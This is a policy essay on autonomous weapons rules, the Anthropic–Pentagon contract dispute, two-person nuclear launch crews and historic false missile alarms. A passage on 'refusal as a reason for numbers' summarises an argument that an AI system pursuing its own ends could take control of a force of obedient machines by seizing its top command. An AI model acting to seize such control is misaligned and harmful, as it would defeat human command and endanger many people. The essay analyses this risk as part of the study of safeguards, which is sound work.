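President Trump ordered a new revision of the directive in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on June 5, 2026. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to complete it and required annual reviews, according to CSIS. The directive had previously gone more than ten years between major updates.

Specialists disagreed about how much needed to change. CSIS wanted a new definition that covers software as well as individual weapons, while Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favoured a more limited update. The wording will soon matter to more of the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and by December an internal memo had set deadlines for organising it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term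 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The terms did not prevent military staffs from using Claude as an adviser, which they did in the Maven targeting system. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical means to enforce its terms.

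In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential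 to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on March 3 and received notice on March 4. That day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

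Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results so far conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | District court, California | Blocks the measures for the time being |
| April 8 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under a 2018 law |
| August 27 | District court, California | Finds the government's measures unlawful |
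| September 25 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in the law she was applying, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

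The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought this could deny the Pentagon functions it needed. Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

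So the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, even though the California court struck down the wider measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that, judging from three earlier cases, it would probably agree.

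OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo that the California order describes, Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". A competitor's private opinion is weaker evidence than Hegseth's January order, which shows that the Pentagon expected every AI supplier to accept any lawful use. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that some OpenAI and Google employees nonetheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

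### Should a supplier set the human requirement?

The government's main argument is that command of the armed forces belongs to the elected President, not to an unelected software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that account is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

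Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. His evidence included an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. In the California case, however, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the use in question. The D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because a military that depends on a model will eventually need its successor, and the supplier decides how to train it.

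Anthropic's argument was mostly about reliability. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails, so it is reasonable for it to state safe operating limits, as an engine maker would. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to control military operations.

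The government could reply that Directive 3000.09 already deals with unreliable weapons, because if Claude is not good enough, it should fail the tests and reviewers should reject the weapon. That holds only if the Pentagon follows the directive. "Any lawful use" does not guarantee that it will, because the directive is a department policy that officials can waive or revise, and a use that violates it may still be lawful. Anthropic's term would have been stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after review.

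The state has a better claim than a supplier to set the general rule, since it answers to voters and has to apply one standard to every weapon. A supplier's terms cover one product, they can change with the company's management, and the Pentagon can avoid them by buying from a competitor. But that does not oblige a supplier to sell its product for every purpose, and a refusal can alert the public to a weakness that the customer would rather not discuss. Neither court decided how much human judgment a weapon needs, which leaves that question with the Pentagon and Congress.

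### How many operators

Directive 3000.09 does not specify how many operators a weapon needs. It has no equivalent of the two-person rule and sets no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. A single operator could supervise fifty armed drones if the reviewers were satisfied that this allowed an appropriate level of judgment.

Some of the rule's other requirements limit crew cuts indirectly. Commanders must use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing and its operators' training. If a system passed its tests with six operators, a commander who ran it with two might be violating this requirement, because the tests would not have shown whether two were enough.

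However, a smaller crew is not among the changes that require a new senior review. A service that substantially altered a weapon's algorithms would have to return to the three officials, but it could apparently halve the crew without doing so if it left the software alone. A ship also keeps its exemption for automatic defences when no one is aboard, provided that it is on deployment and a remote operator can still stop the firing.

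## Missile launch crews: why two officers

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no minimum number of operators, but the Air Force never leaves one person alone with a nuclear weapon. Its missile crews have worked in pairs since the 1960s, and it intends to keep the two-person crews when it replaces their missiles.

### A shift underground

The United States has about 400 Minuteman III missiles on alert and 450 silos across five states. Each group of ten silos has a launch center, an underground capsule where two officers work a 24-hour shift. Their console dates from the mid-1990s and exchanges messages with the missiles through buried cables.

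On an ordinary day, the crew monitors the missiles and deals with faults and alarms. To launch, both officers must turn keys and switches at the same moment, and the controls are too far apart for one person to do both jobs. On the Titan II, an older missile, one person could not reach both switches in time (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

A launch also needs a vote from a second crew, and unlock codes that arrive only with the order. Five launch centers form a squadron that shares fifty silos, and any two of the five can supply the votes, so four officers in two places have to act. The arrangement protects against a crew that launches without orders, and also against one that refuses a valid order, because other crews can override its attempt to block the launch.

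### The two-person rule

The two-person rule requires two authorised, qualified people to be present, or to act together, for a sensitive nuclear task. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the rule is meant to stop anyone acting alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or doing something unauthorised to it. The rule covers weapons, weapon systems and certain critical components, so it applies to maintenance teams as well as launch crews.

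The U.S. Air Force required each member of the two-person team to have nuclear safety training, be assigned to the task, know its safety requirements and be able to promptly detect a wrong or unauthorised step. Even an alert guard would not count as the second person if the guard could not tell a routine test from sabotage.

The Air Force marks the places where the rule applies as no-lone zones, where nobody may be alone. A violation occurs when a lone person in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or critical component, even if they touch nothing. Under an earlier version of the instruction, not every momentary breach was a violation. The 2013 version also allowed an exception for emergencies that immediately threatened people's safety or a weapon's security, but not for war exercises. In 2020 the Air Force replaced this instruction and several others with a single one,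 *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program*.

Both members of a team must also hold certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. Officials review a candidate's background, medical record and conduct before granting it, and commanders can suspend it later if, for example, an officer starts drinking heavily. Screening reduces the chance that an officer is dangerous, and the two-person rule limits what a dangerous officer can do. If one in a thousand certified officers were dangerous, random assignment would pair two of them about once in a million teams.

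That figure is optimistic because it assumes that the two officers' failures are independent. Officers who train and live together can pick up the same bad habits. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. The cheating did not involve any attempt to misuse a missile, but it shows that officers may not object when a colleague breaks the rules.

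### Whether software could be the second officer

Software could do part of the second officer's job. It could compare each action with the checklist, detect a wrongly entered code and keep monitoring all night. While one officer is asleep and can't monitor the other, the protection comes mostly from locks and switches that one person cannot operate alone.

An AI adviser, however good, cannot stop an officer who intends to do something unauthorised, because the officer already knows the act is forbidden and can ignore any warning. To stop the officer, the software would need the power to lock the console or withhold a launch command. Software with that power would no longer be an adviser. It would hold some of the decision authority that now belongs to a person, and a fault in it could block a valid order.

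Replacing the second officer with AI would also create a risk of common-cause failure. All the launch centers would presumably run the same program, so one hidden flaw or successful hack could remove the second check from every capsule at once. An enemy trying to do the same with human officers would have to recruit dozens of them without any reporting it.

A better argument for one-person crews does not depend on AI. If each capsule held one officer, a normal launch would still take two people in two places, plus codes from higher command. The second officer in each capsule therefore adds less protection against an unauthorised launch than the two keys suggest. But each officer would spend hours alone with the launch equipment, and the two-person rule forbids that opportunity to tamper. Two conspirators could also do what now takes four. A program that gives the officer better advice would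 not reduce either risk. Better locks and remote monitoring might, but the Air Force would have to redesign and test the capsule to find out.

The size of a bomber crew, unlike that of a missile launch crew, depends mainly on how much work there is in the aircraft. The crew has to fly, navigate, manage the weapons and deal with enemy radar, and a machine that takes over one of these tasks may remove the need for a crew member. The Air Force dropped the tail gunner from the B-52 in 1991, after guns had become of little use against modern missiles. The same reasoning could not justify removing a missileer, because the second officer is there mainly to ensure that neither officer can act alone.

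### One person at the top

Servicing some parts of a nuclear weapon requires two people, but the President can order the use of the whole arsenal alone. American doctrine defines nuclear command and control as authority exercised "by the President as the chief executive and head of state", as Shanahan quotes it.

Launch officers work in pairs so that nobody can use a weapon without a valid order. An order from the President is valid by definition, so a second person at that level would have to judge whether it was wise or lawful. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Stefan Torges (2026) of the research organisation Forethought uses "integrity of command" for safeguards that make forces act only on genuine orders, and "soundness of command" for safeguards that check the orders themselves. He observes that commanders readily accept integrity safeguards, which protect their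 control, but often resist soundness safeguards, which limit it.

This explains the American arrangement fairly well. A President has good reason to want two officers in each capsule, but little reason to want a second person to have to approve the launch order. Sole authority can also be defended on military grounds, since an attack that killed or cut off the second person might leave the country unable to respond. That argument is much weaker for first use, when nobody has attacked yet and there may be days to reach the second person.

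An AI adviser might give the President a clearer account of the options, but the President would still need nobody's consent to order a launch, while the launch capsule would still need two officers. Software cannot serve as the second person in either place.

### Refusal as a reason for numbers

Torges also argues for keeping many people as a safeguard against corrupt orders, separate from the need to catch rogue officers. Armed forces expect obedience but leave their members some room to question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A corrupt order therefore depends on many people who might resist it. If perfectly obedient machines replaced them, a hacker, a coup leader or an AI system pursuing its own ends could control the whole force by taking over its top command. Torges thinks the risk rises well before machines replace every soldier, because a handful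 of people or machines is easier to compromise than a thousand.

He sees the process starting with "loyal wingman" drones, several of which follow a single crewed aircraft. They replace human wingmen, who could have hesitated or refused.

This argument is weak for missile crews, however, because the Air Force trains them to carry out valid orders, screens out likely refusers and gives them no reasons they could use to judge an order. Colonel Johnny Galbert, then commander of the missile wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, told the Associated Press that he wanted young officers "to be able to interpret what higher headquarters is telling them". He called this the human in the loop. He probably meant working out what a genuine order requires, rather than using discretion.

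The squadron's design also makes isolated refusals ineffective. Suppose that each officer has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. A two-officer crew then fails to act about 2 percent of the time, twice as often as a crew of one. But any two of the squadron's five crews are enough for a launch, so at least four crews must refuse to prevent it. The chance of that is

5 × 0.0199⁴ × 0.9801 + 0.0199⁵ ≈ 0.0000008,

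or about one in 1.3 million. With one officer in each capsule it would be about one in 20 million. The second officer multiplies the chance of an effective refusal by about sixteen and still leaves it negligible.

Refusals would not be independent, since many crews might refuse together if they all knew that the order was mad. But crews sitting underground with a coded message are unlikely to know. Torges's argument has much more force when a general orders soldiers to occupy their own parliament, because the soldiers can see what they are doing. He suggests that refusal could rest on narrow grounds such as legality. In the nuclear chain, the power to refuse on such grounds would be most useful to senior officers who know the target and the circumstances, and adding officers in the capsules would do little to provide it.

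His essay does support keeping the capsules separate. He recommends limiting how much of a force any one person or machine can reach, so that a single compromise does only partial damage. By that standard, the number of launch centers matters as well as the number of officers in each.

### What Sentinel changes

The Air Force is replacing Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel. Air Force Global Strike Command confirms in a March 2026 fact sheet, *LGM-35A Sentinel*, that launch crews will still consist of two officers on alert around the clock. However, the number of crews will probably fall.

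Minuteman has 45 launch centers. Officials plan 24 for Sentinel, plus three command centers for the missile wings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring ‘More Capability Faster,’ Top Commanders Say*. The Air Force will replace the 450 silos one for one, so each launch center will have an average of nearly 19 silos instead of 10. One compromised launch center could then affect more of the force, unless the new system requires more crews to agree to a launch.

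The layout may still change. The Air Force finished its environmental review of the program in 2023, when it expected to reuse the old silos, but decided in 2025 to build new ones. *Air Force seeks public input on revised Sentinel plans for Montana* (Collier, 2026) reports that the Air Force gave notice of a supplementary review on October 9, 2026. Up to 120 of the new silos might stand on land the Air Force does not yet own, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026).

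Sentinel also depends much more on software than Minuteman does. Minuteman's buried cables form a closed system that a hacker would have to dig to reach, and crews change the missiles' targeting codes by a manual, mechanical process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called Sentinel's software development "a high risk" because of its scale, complexity and unusual requirements. Colonel Charles Clegg, the program manager at the time, replied that Sentinel would also run on a closed network, with extra defences at the boundary and inside.

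More software makes it technically easier to automate a launch, but it also gives the Air Force more reason to keep a step that a hacker cannot perform. Two officers turning keys are such a step only if the missile cannot launch without the key turns. If the keys only send a request to a program, an intruder who controls the program may be able to send the same request without them.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Air Force plans to first launch the Minuteman's replacement from a test pad in 2027, and Global Strike Command expects the first operational missiles in the early 2030s. Some Minuteman missiles will stay in service into the 2050s. The Air Force will therefore have to staff old and new launch centers side by side for years, and could need more launch officers during the changeover than it does now.

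### How many officers a smaller crew would save

A simple calculation shows how much the second officer costs. Assume that each officer works eight 24-hour alerts a month. An average month has 30.4 days, so a two-person post needs 60.8 officer-shifts a month, and

60.8 ÷ 8 = 7.6 officers.

For 45 posts that comes to about 342 officers. Crews of one would halve the number and save about 171.

The assumption about shifts matters because two officers can cover 24 hours by taking turns sleeping, whereas a lone officer would have to stay awake throughout. The Air Force would therefore probably need to split the day into two 12-hour shifts, and the saving would then depend on how often each officer could travel to a remote capsule.

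| Launch centers | Officers on duty in each | Length of shift | Shifts per officer per month | Officers needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2 | 24 hours | 8 | 342 | none |
| 45 | 1 | 24 hours | 8 | 171 | 171 |
| 45 | 1 | 12 hours | 12 | 228 | 114 |
| 45 | 1 | 12 hours | 8 | 342 | none |
| 24 | 2 | 24 hours | 8 | 182 | 160 |

If officers still travelled to the capsule only eight times a month, one-person crews would not reduce the number of officers the Air Force needs. Each officer would spend half as many hours on alert.

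The last row shows that cutting the number of launch centers to 24 would save almost as many officers as removing the second officer from all 45, and every crew would still have two people. The saving falls to about 137 officers if the three new wing command centers need crews of the same size. This saving comes from rebuilding the sites and their connections, so no machine has to do the second officer's job.

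These totals exclude leave, illness, training, instructors and supervisors. If each officer were unavailable for one month a year, the present system would need about 373 officers instead of 342, and the largest possible reduction would rise from 171 to 187.

Removing 171 officers would still be a small cut to the missile workforce, which also includes guards, helicopter crews, mechanics and cooks. If the wings employed 8,000 people, a round number chosen for illustration, the cut would be about 2 percent. To save labour, the Air Force would do better to look at the rest of the workforce.

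### AI for the maintenance records

On July 24, 2026, the Air Force asked companies for information about an AI agent to manage Minuteman III maintenance data, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). The data are in about 60 separate systems, from shared networks to the hard drives of individual computers. Staff spend many hours combining the data to answer questions such as when a part will need replacing.

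The agent would collect design drawings, maintenance records and other data, and display them in one place in nearly real time. Earlier attempts to bring the data together failed. The Air Force wants the agent to cut manual work by a "measurable amount", which it would negotiate with the contractor. At first the agent would handle only sensitive unclassified information, though the Air Force might later add material classified as secret. Under the request, AI would have no part in launching or operating the missiles.

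Using software to predict when missile parts will fail avoids most of the problems of replacing a launch officer. If the software wrongly predicts a failure, a technician usually has time to inspect the part. A missed fault is more serious because it could leave a missile unable to launch, but it would not give anyone the power to launch one. Under the two-person rule, a team that opens up a missile also still needs two qualified people, however good its records are.

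AI may reduce work in the field only modestly. Maintenance crews work outdoors at 20 or even 40 degrees below zero, and one senior maintainer told the Associated Press, "An iPad won't survive a Montana winter." Some teams have gone back to a binder and pen. When crews at Malmstrom tried radio tags to track equipment, the tags created security weaknesses. An AI agent could read records indoors, but somebody would still have to enter what the crew wrote in the binder.

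## Early-warning posts: the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile crews cannot tell whether a launch order responds to a real attack. Warning crews, at the start of the chain, have to judge whether an attack is real, and the word "informing" in the nuclear pledge covers their work. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, warning crews had to deal with attacks that appeared on their screens but were not happening.

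### November 9, 1979: a test on live screens

NORAD ran its warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In November 1979 it was testing new software there by simulating World War III on an offline backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. On November 9 the simulated attack somehow reached NORAD's live display. It also appeared at the Pentagon's command center and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

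NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for responding to a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the President. William Odom, then a military aide at the White House, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that their direct feeds from the satellites and some radars contradicted the display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have tracked them detected none.

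The officers in the conference jointly concluded that the attack was false, so no single person stopped the alarm. Brown says this took less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the President's emergency command plane, without him aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told President Carter within two weeks of the alarm that no nuclear forces had done so. Brown's account is probably better evidence, although he had a reason to be reassuring.

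Newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), because test software had moved into the live display for unexplained reasons. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure or say whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused the money. After the false alarm, it got a separate test facility for $16 million, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

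Before that facility opened, test data entered the system as real data twice more, on March 5 and 6, 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the second case to an operator in Australia who put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once because they knew tests were under way and a general was supervising.

### June 3, 1980: a faulty chip

On May 28, 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a backup command center in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Officers dismissed the numbers and NORAD started looking for a fault. The same fault caused a much longer alarm six days later, at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time.

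Three accounts allow a fairly exact timeline, though they disagree on some details: the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Budura's NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), and a reconstruction on the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023).

| Minutes after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, and seconds later 200 |
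| 2 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
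| 15 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports no threat |
| 32 to 33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles that had already landed, which anyone still at work in the Pentagon could rule out.

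NORAD's own screen never showed the false attack, because its data arrived by a different route from the messages NORAD sent to the other posts. NORAD's officers could therefore say with confidence that nothing was happening, but they had no display of the false messages the other posts were receiving, which they had to explain. In November 1979, by contrast, NORAD's main display had been wrong, and the other posts' direct feeds had exposed the error.

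Hart and Goldwater concluded that the whole system had worked properly, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. The blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces is much more critical, and asks why the duty officer moved to a more serious conference ten minutes later if every post knew within minutes that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater say the officer did so to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. That explanation is odd, because the more serious conference led to the launch of the Pacific command plane. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the President's command plane near Washington also taxied into position, but a watch officer ordered it to hold there.

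On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and its controller again sent crews to their aircraft. NORAD dismissed the warning within about four minutes, but SAC's alert lasted seventeen. Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's caution, arguing that bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack and that starting their engines does not send them to war. That argument is fair for June 3 but harder to accept for June 6, when NORAD was looking for exactly this error.

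At least one of these alarms nearly reached the President. Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at about three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former official. Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980, which fits the time of night.

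### September 26, 1983: five missiles

No public Soviet document is as detailed as the American memos. The account of the 1983 alarm comes mainly from the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who described it to journalists years later, so its timing is less certain.

Shortly after midnight, Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new network of infrared satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, with its highest reliability rating. Petrov had little other evidence. Ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, many minutes after launch. Officers watching the satellite images saw no missile, but poor light made this weak evidence.

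Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said the odds that he was right were about even. The radars then detected no missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

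Petrov's job was to inform his superiors, who would still have had to believe the warning and order a launch, so it is too strong to say that he alone prevented a war. But if he had reported the alarm as a real attack, they would have had very little time to decide, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

His reasoning would also have failed in the American cases. Five missiles were implausibly few for an attack, but the American warnings showed 1,400 or 2,020, which looked like the massive strike that both sides had prepared for. The American officers therefore needed evidence from another source.

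### Why independence matters more than numbers

Dual phenomenology, the use of both infrared satellites and radars, can provide that evidence. Sunlit clouds do not cause false alarms on radar, but other things can. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive.

On October 3, 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a missile from a submarine would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was part of an old rocket falling from orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes listening to the call and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.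 A second radar of the same type is a useful check, but a falling rocket could cause the same error in both if it were in view of both. An infrared satellite would be a better check because it detects the heat of a burning motor, and this rocket's motor had burned out long before.

Using two kinds of sensor protects only against errors that begin in the sensors. The errors of November 1979 and June 1980 began in NORAD's computers and communications equipment, after the point where data from the different sensors were combined. A fault there can make all the sensors appear to agree. The checks that worked bypassed the fault.

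An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that two officers review each warning, that each fails to recognise a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and that either can stop it. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1 percent of the time. Now suppose that both use the same AI display, and that half of each officer's misses happen because the display is wrong. In 5 percent of false alarms the display misleads both of them. Each also misses about 5 percent for reasons of their own. The chance that both miss is then roughly

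0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.0525,

or about 5.25 percent. A third officer with the same display lowers it only to

0.05 + (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5.01 percent. Adding any number of officers would leave it at 5 percent or more. If the third officer instead has a separate satellite feed and independently misses 10 percent of false alarms, the figure falls to about 0.5 percent.

The display can even make the pair less reliable while improving each officer's performance. Suppose that it removes most of the officers' own mistakes, so that the share of false alarms each officer misses falls from 10 percent to 6, with 5 percent missed because of the display and 1 percent for other reasons. The chance that both miss would still rise from 1 percent to about 5. Testing the officers individually would not reveal this increase.

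Independent checks also raise the chance that a warning of a real attack is stopped. If two officers would each wrongly dismiss a real attack 10 percent of the time, and either can stop the warning, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of them will. Waiting for the radars takes time as well. Blair argued that when American planners adopted the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s, they weakened the older practice of confirming an attack.

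### What Petrov's case does not prove

Warning crews have never faced a real attack, so the Petrov case, often cited as proof that human judgment protects against false alarms, is weaker evidence than it looks. None of the 147 possible threats that American officers discussed in 1979 and early 1980 was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record. A good record of dismissing false alarms is therefore little evidence that the same people would recognise a real attack.

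Hart and Goldwater raised a version of this problem when they asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if an enemy had first put stray data into the system. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. This becomes more plausible as crews get better at dismissing computer faults.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because if an officer had failed to stop a false alarm and nuclear war had followed, there might be no historians to study it. Petrov thought other officers on that shift might have reported an attack, in which case the outcome depended partly on who was on duty that night.

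People have also misread correct data. On December 7, 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected a large formation of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took their call assumed the aircraft were American bombers and told them not to worry, less than an hour before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing.

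Officers can also handle ambiguous data well. In March 1980 NORAD detected real Soviet missiles whose possible landing area seemed to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, once they knew the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). They had enough time to wait for sensor data that could settle the question.

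### What AI could improve

The most obvious use of AI is to reduce false tracks. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that classifies objects as missiles or non-missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Software could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, and check sensor readings for unusual patterns that suggest a fault. Such programs might have identified the falling rocket of October 1979 or the sunlight of 1983 if their developers had included such cases.

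AI could also compare sources faster than a person can. In June 1980 a program that continuously compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor feeds could have reported the contradiction within the first second. Such a program would not have needed modern AI, and NORAD later added programs to check that its outgoing messages matched the original data. But an automatic check that NORAD installed after June 3 to block the false data failed to stop the same fault on June 6.

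Warning crews do much routine work that software might reduce. The American posts held about seven missile display conferences a day in 1979 and early 1980, nearly all over harmless events or changes to the sensors. If software could settle most of these, the crew would have more time for the few that matter. But the crew would also get less practice at judging odd data together, and such practice may be one reason the officers of 1980 recognised the false attack so quickly.

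### Why it could make warning worse

Developers have data on many missile tests and space launches, so an AI system can learn what a launch looks like. But they have no data on a large nuclear attack, so they would have to simulate one based on what they expect an enemy to do. An enemy who acted differently, or a new kind of natural event, could mislead the system when nobody had time to investigate.

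The rarity of attacks also makes accurate software less useful than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one warning in a million is a real attack, and that a program correctly classifies 99.9 percent of both real and false warnings. Out of a million warnings, it would almost certainly flag the real attack, but also about 1,000 false ones. About 999 in 1,000 of its attack reports would therefore be wrong. An officer who knew only that the program was "99.9 percent accurate" might believe that nearly all of them were right.

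Agahi adds that deciding whether a launch is a threat requires knowledge of the political and military situation, which an AI system may lack. This objection may weaken as systems take in more intelligence. But if a system used political intelligence to interpret sensor data, its warnings would be less independent of that intelligence. In a crisis, it might classify an ambiguous launch as hostile because relations were bad, and leaders might then treat the warning as new evidence of hostility.

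The most serious danger is that a well-designed AI display would show every post the same fused, convincing picture. If that picture were wrong, officers would lack a clue they had in 1980, when they became suspicious partly because different posts saw different numbers. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces makes a similar point about telephone calls. In 1980 a worried officer could call NORAD, which knew what its sensors had detected. If an AI system had produced the assessment and NORAD did not understand how, the call might not resolve the officer's doubts.

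Defenders of fusion can reply that people also combine sources badly, especially when they have only a few minutes at night, and that officers could keep the separate feeds beside the fused display. That would preserve much of the protection if the officers look at the feeds. The June 1980 alarms suggest that this is not guaranteed. SAC's controllers had direct feeds showing no attack, but they still sent crews to their aircraft because of what the other display showed.

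### Proposals for AI in early warning

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities and risks, and that nuclear-armed states should agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, largely hold the same position. They call China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 a valuable first step but say much work remains. They also thought, in June 2026, that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, although the Pentagon was making some progress, for example in protecting nuclear command networks from hackers.

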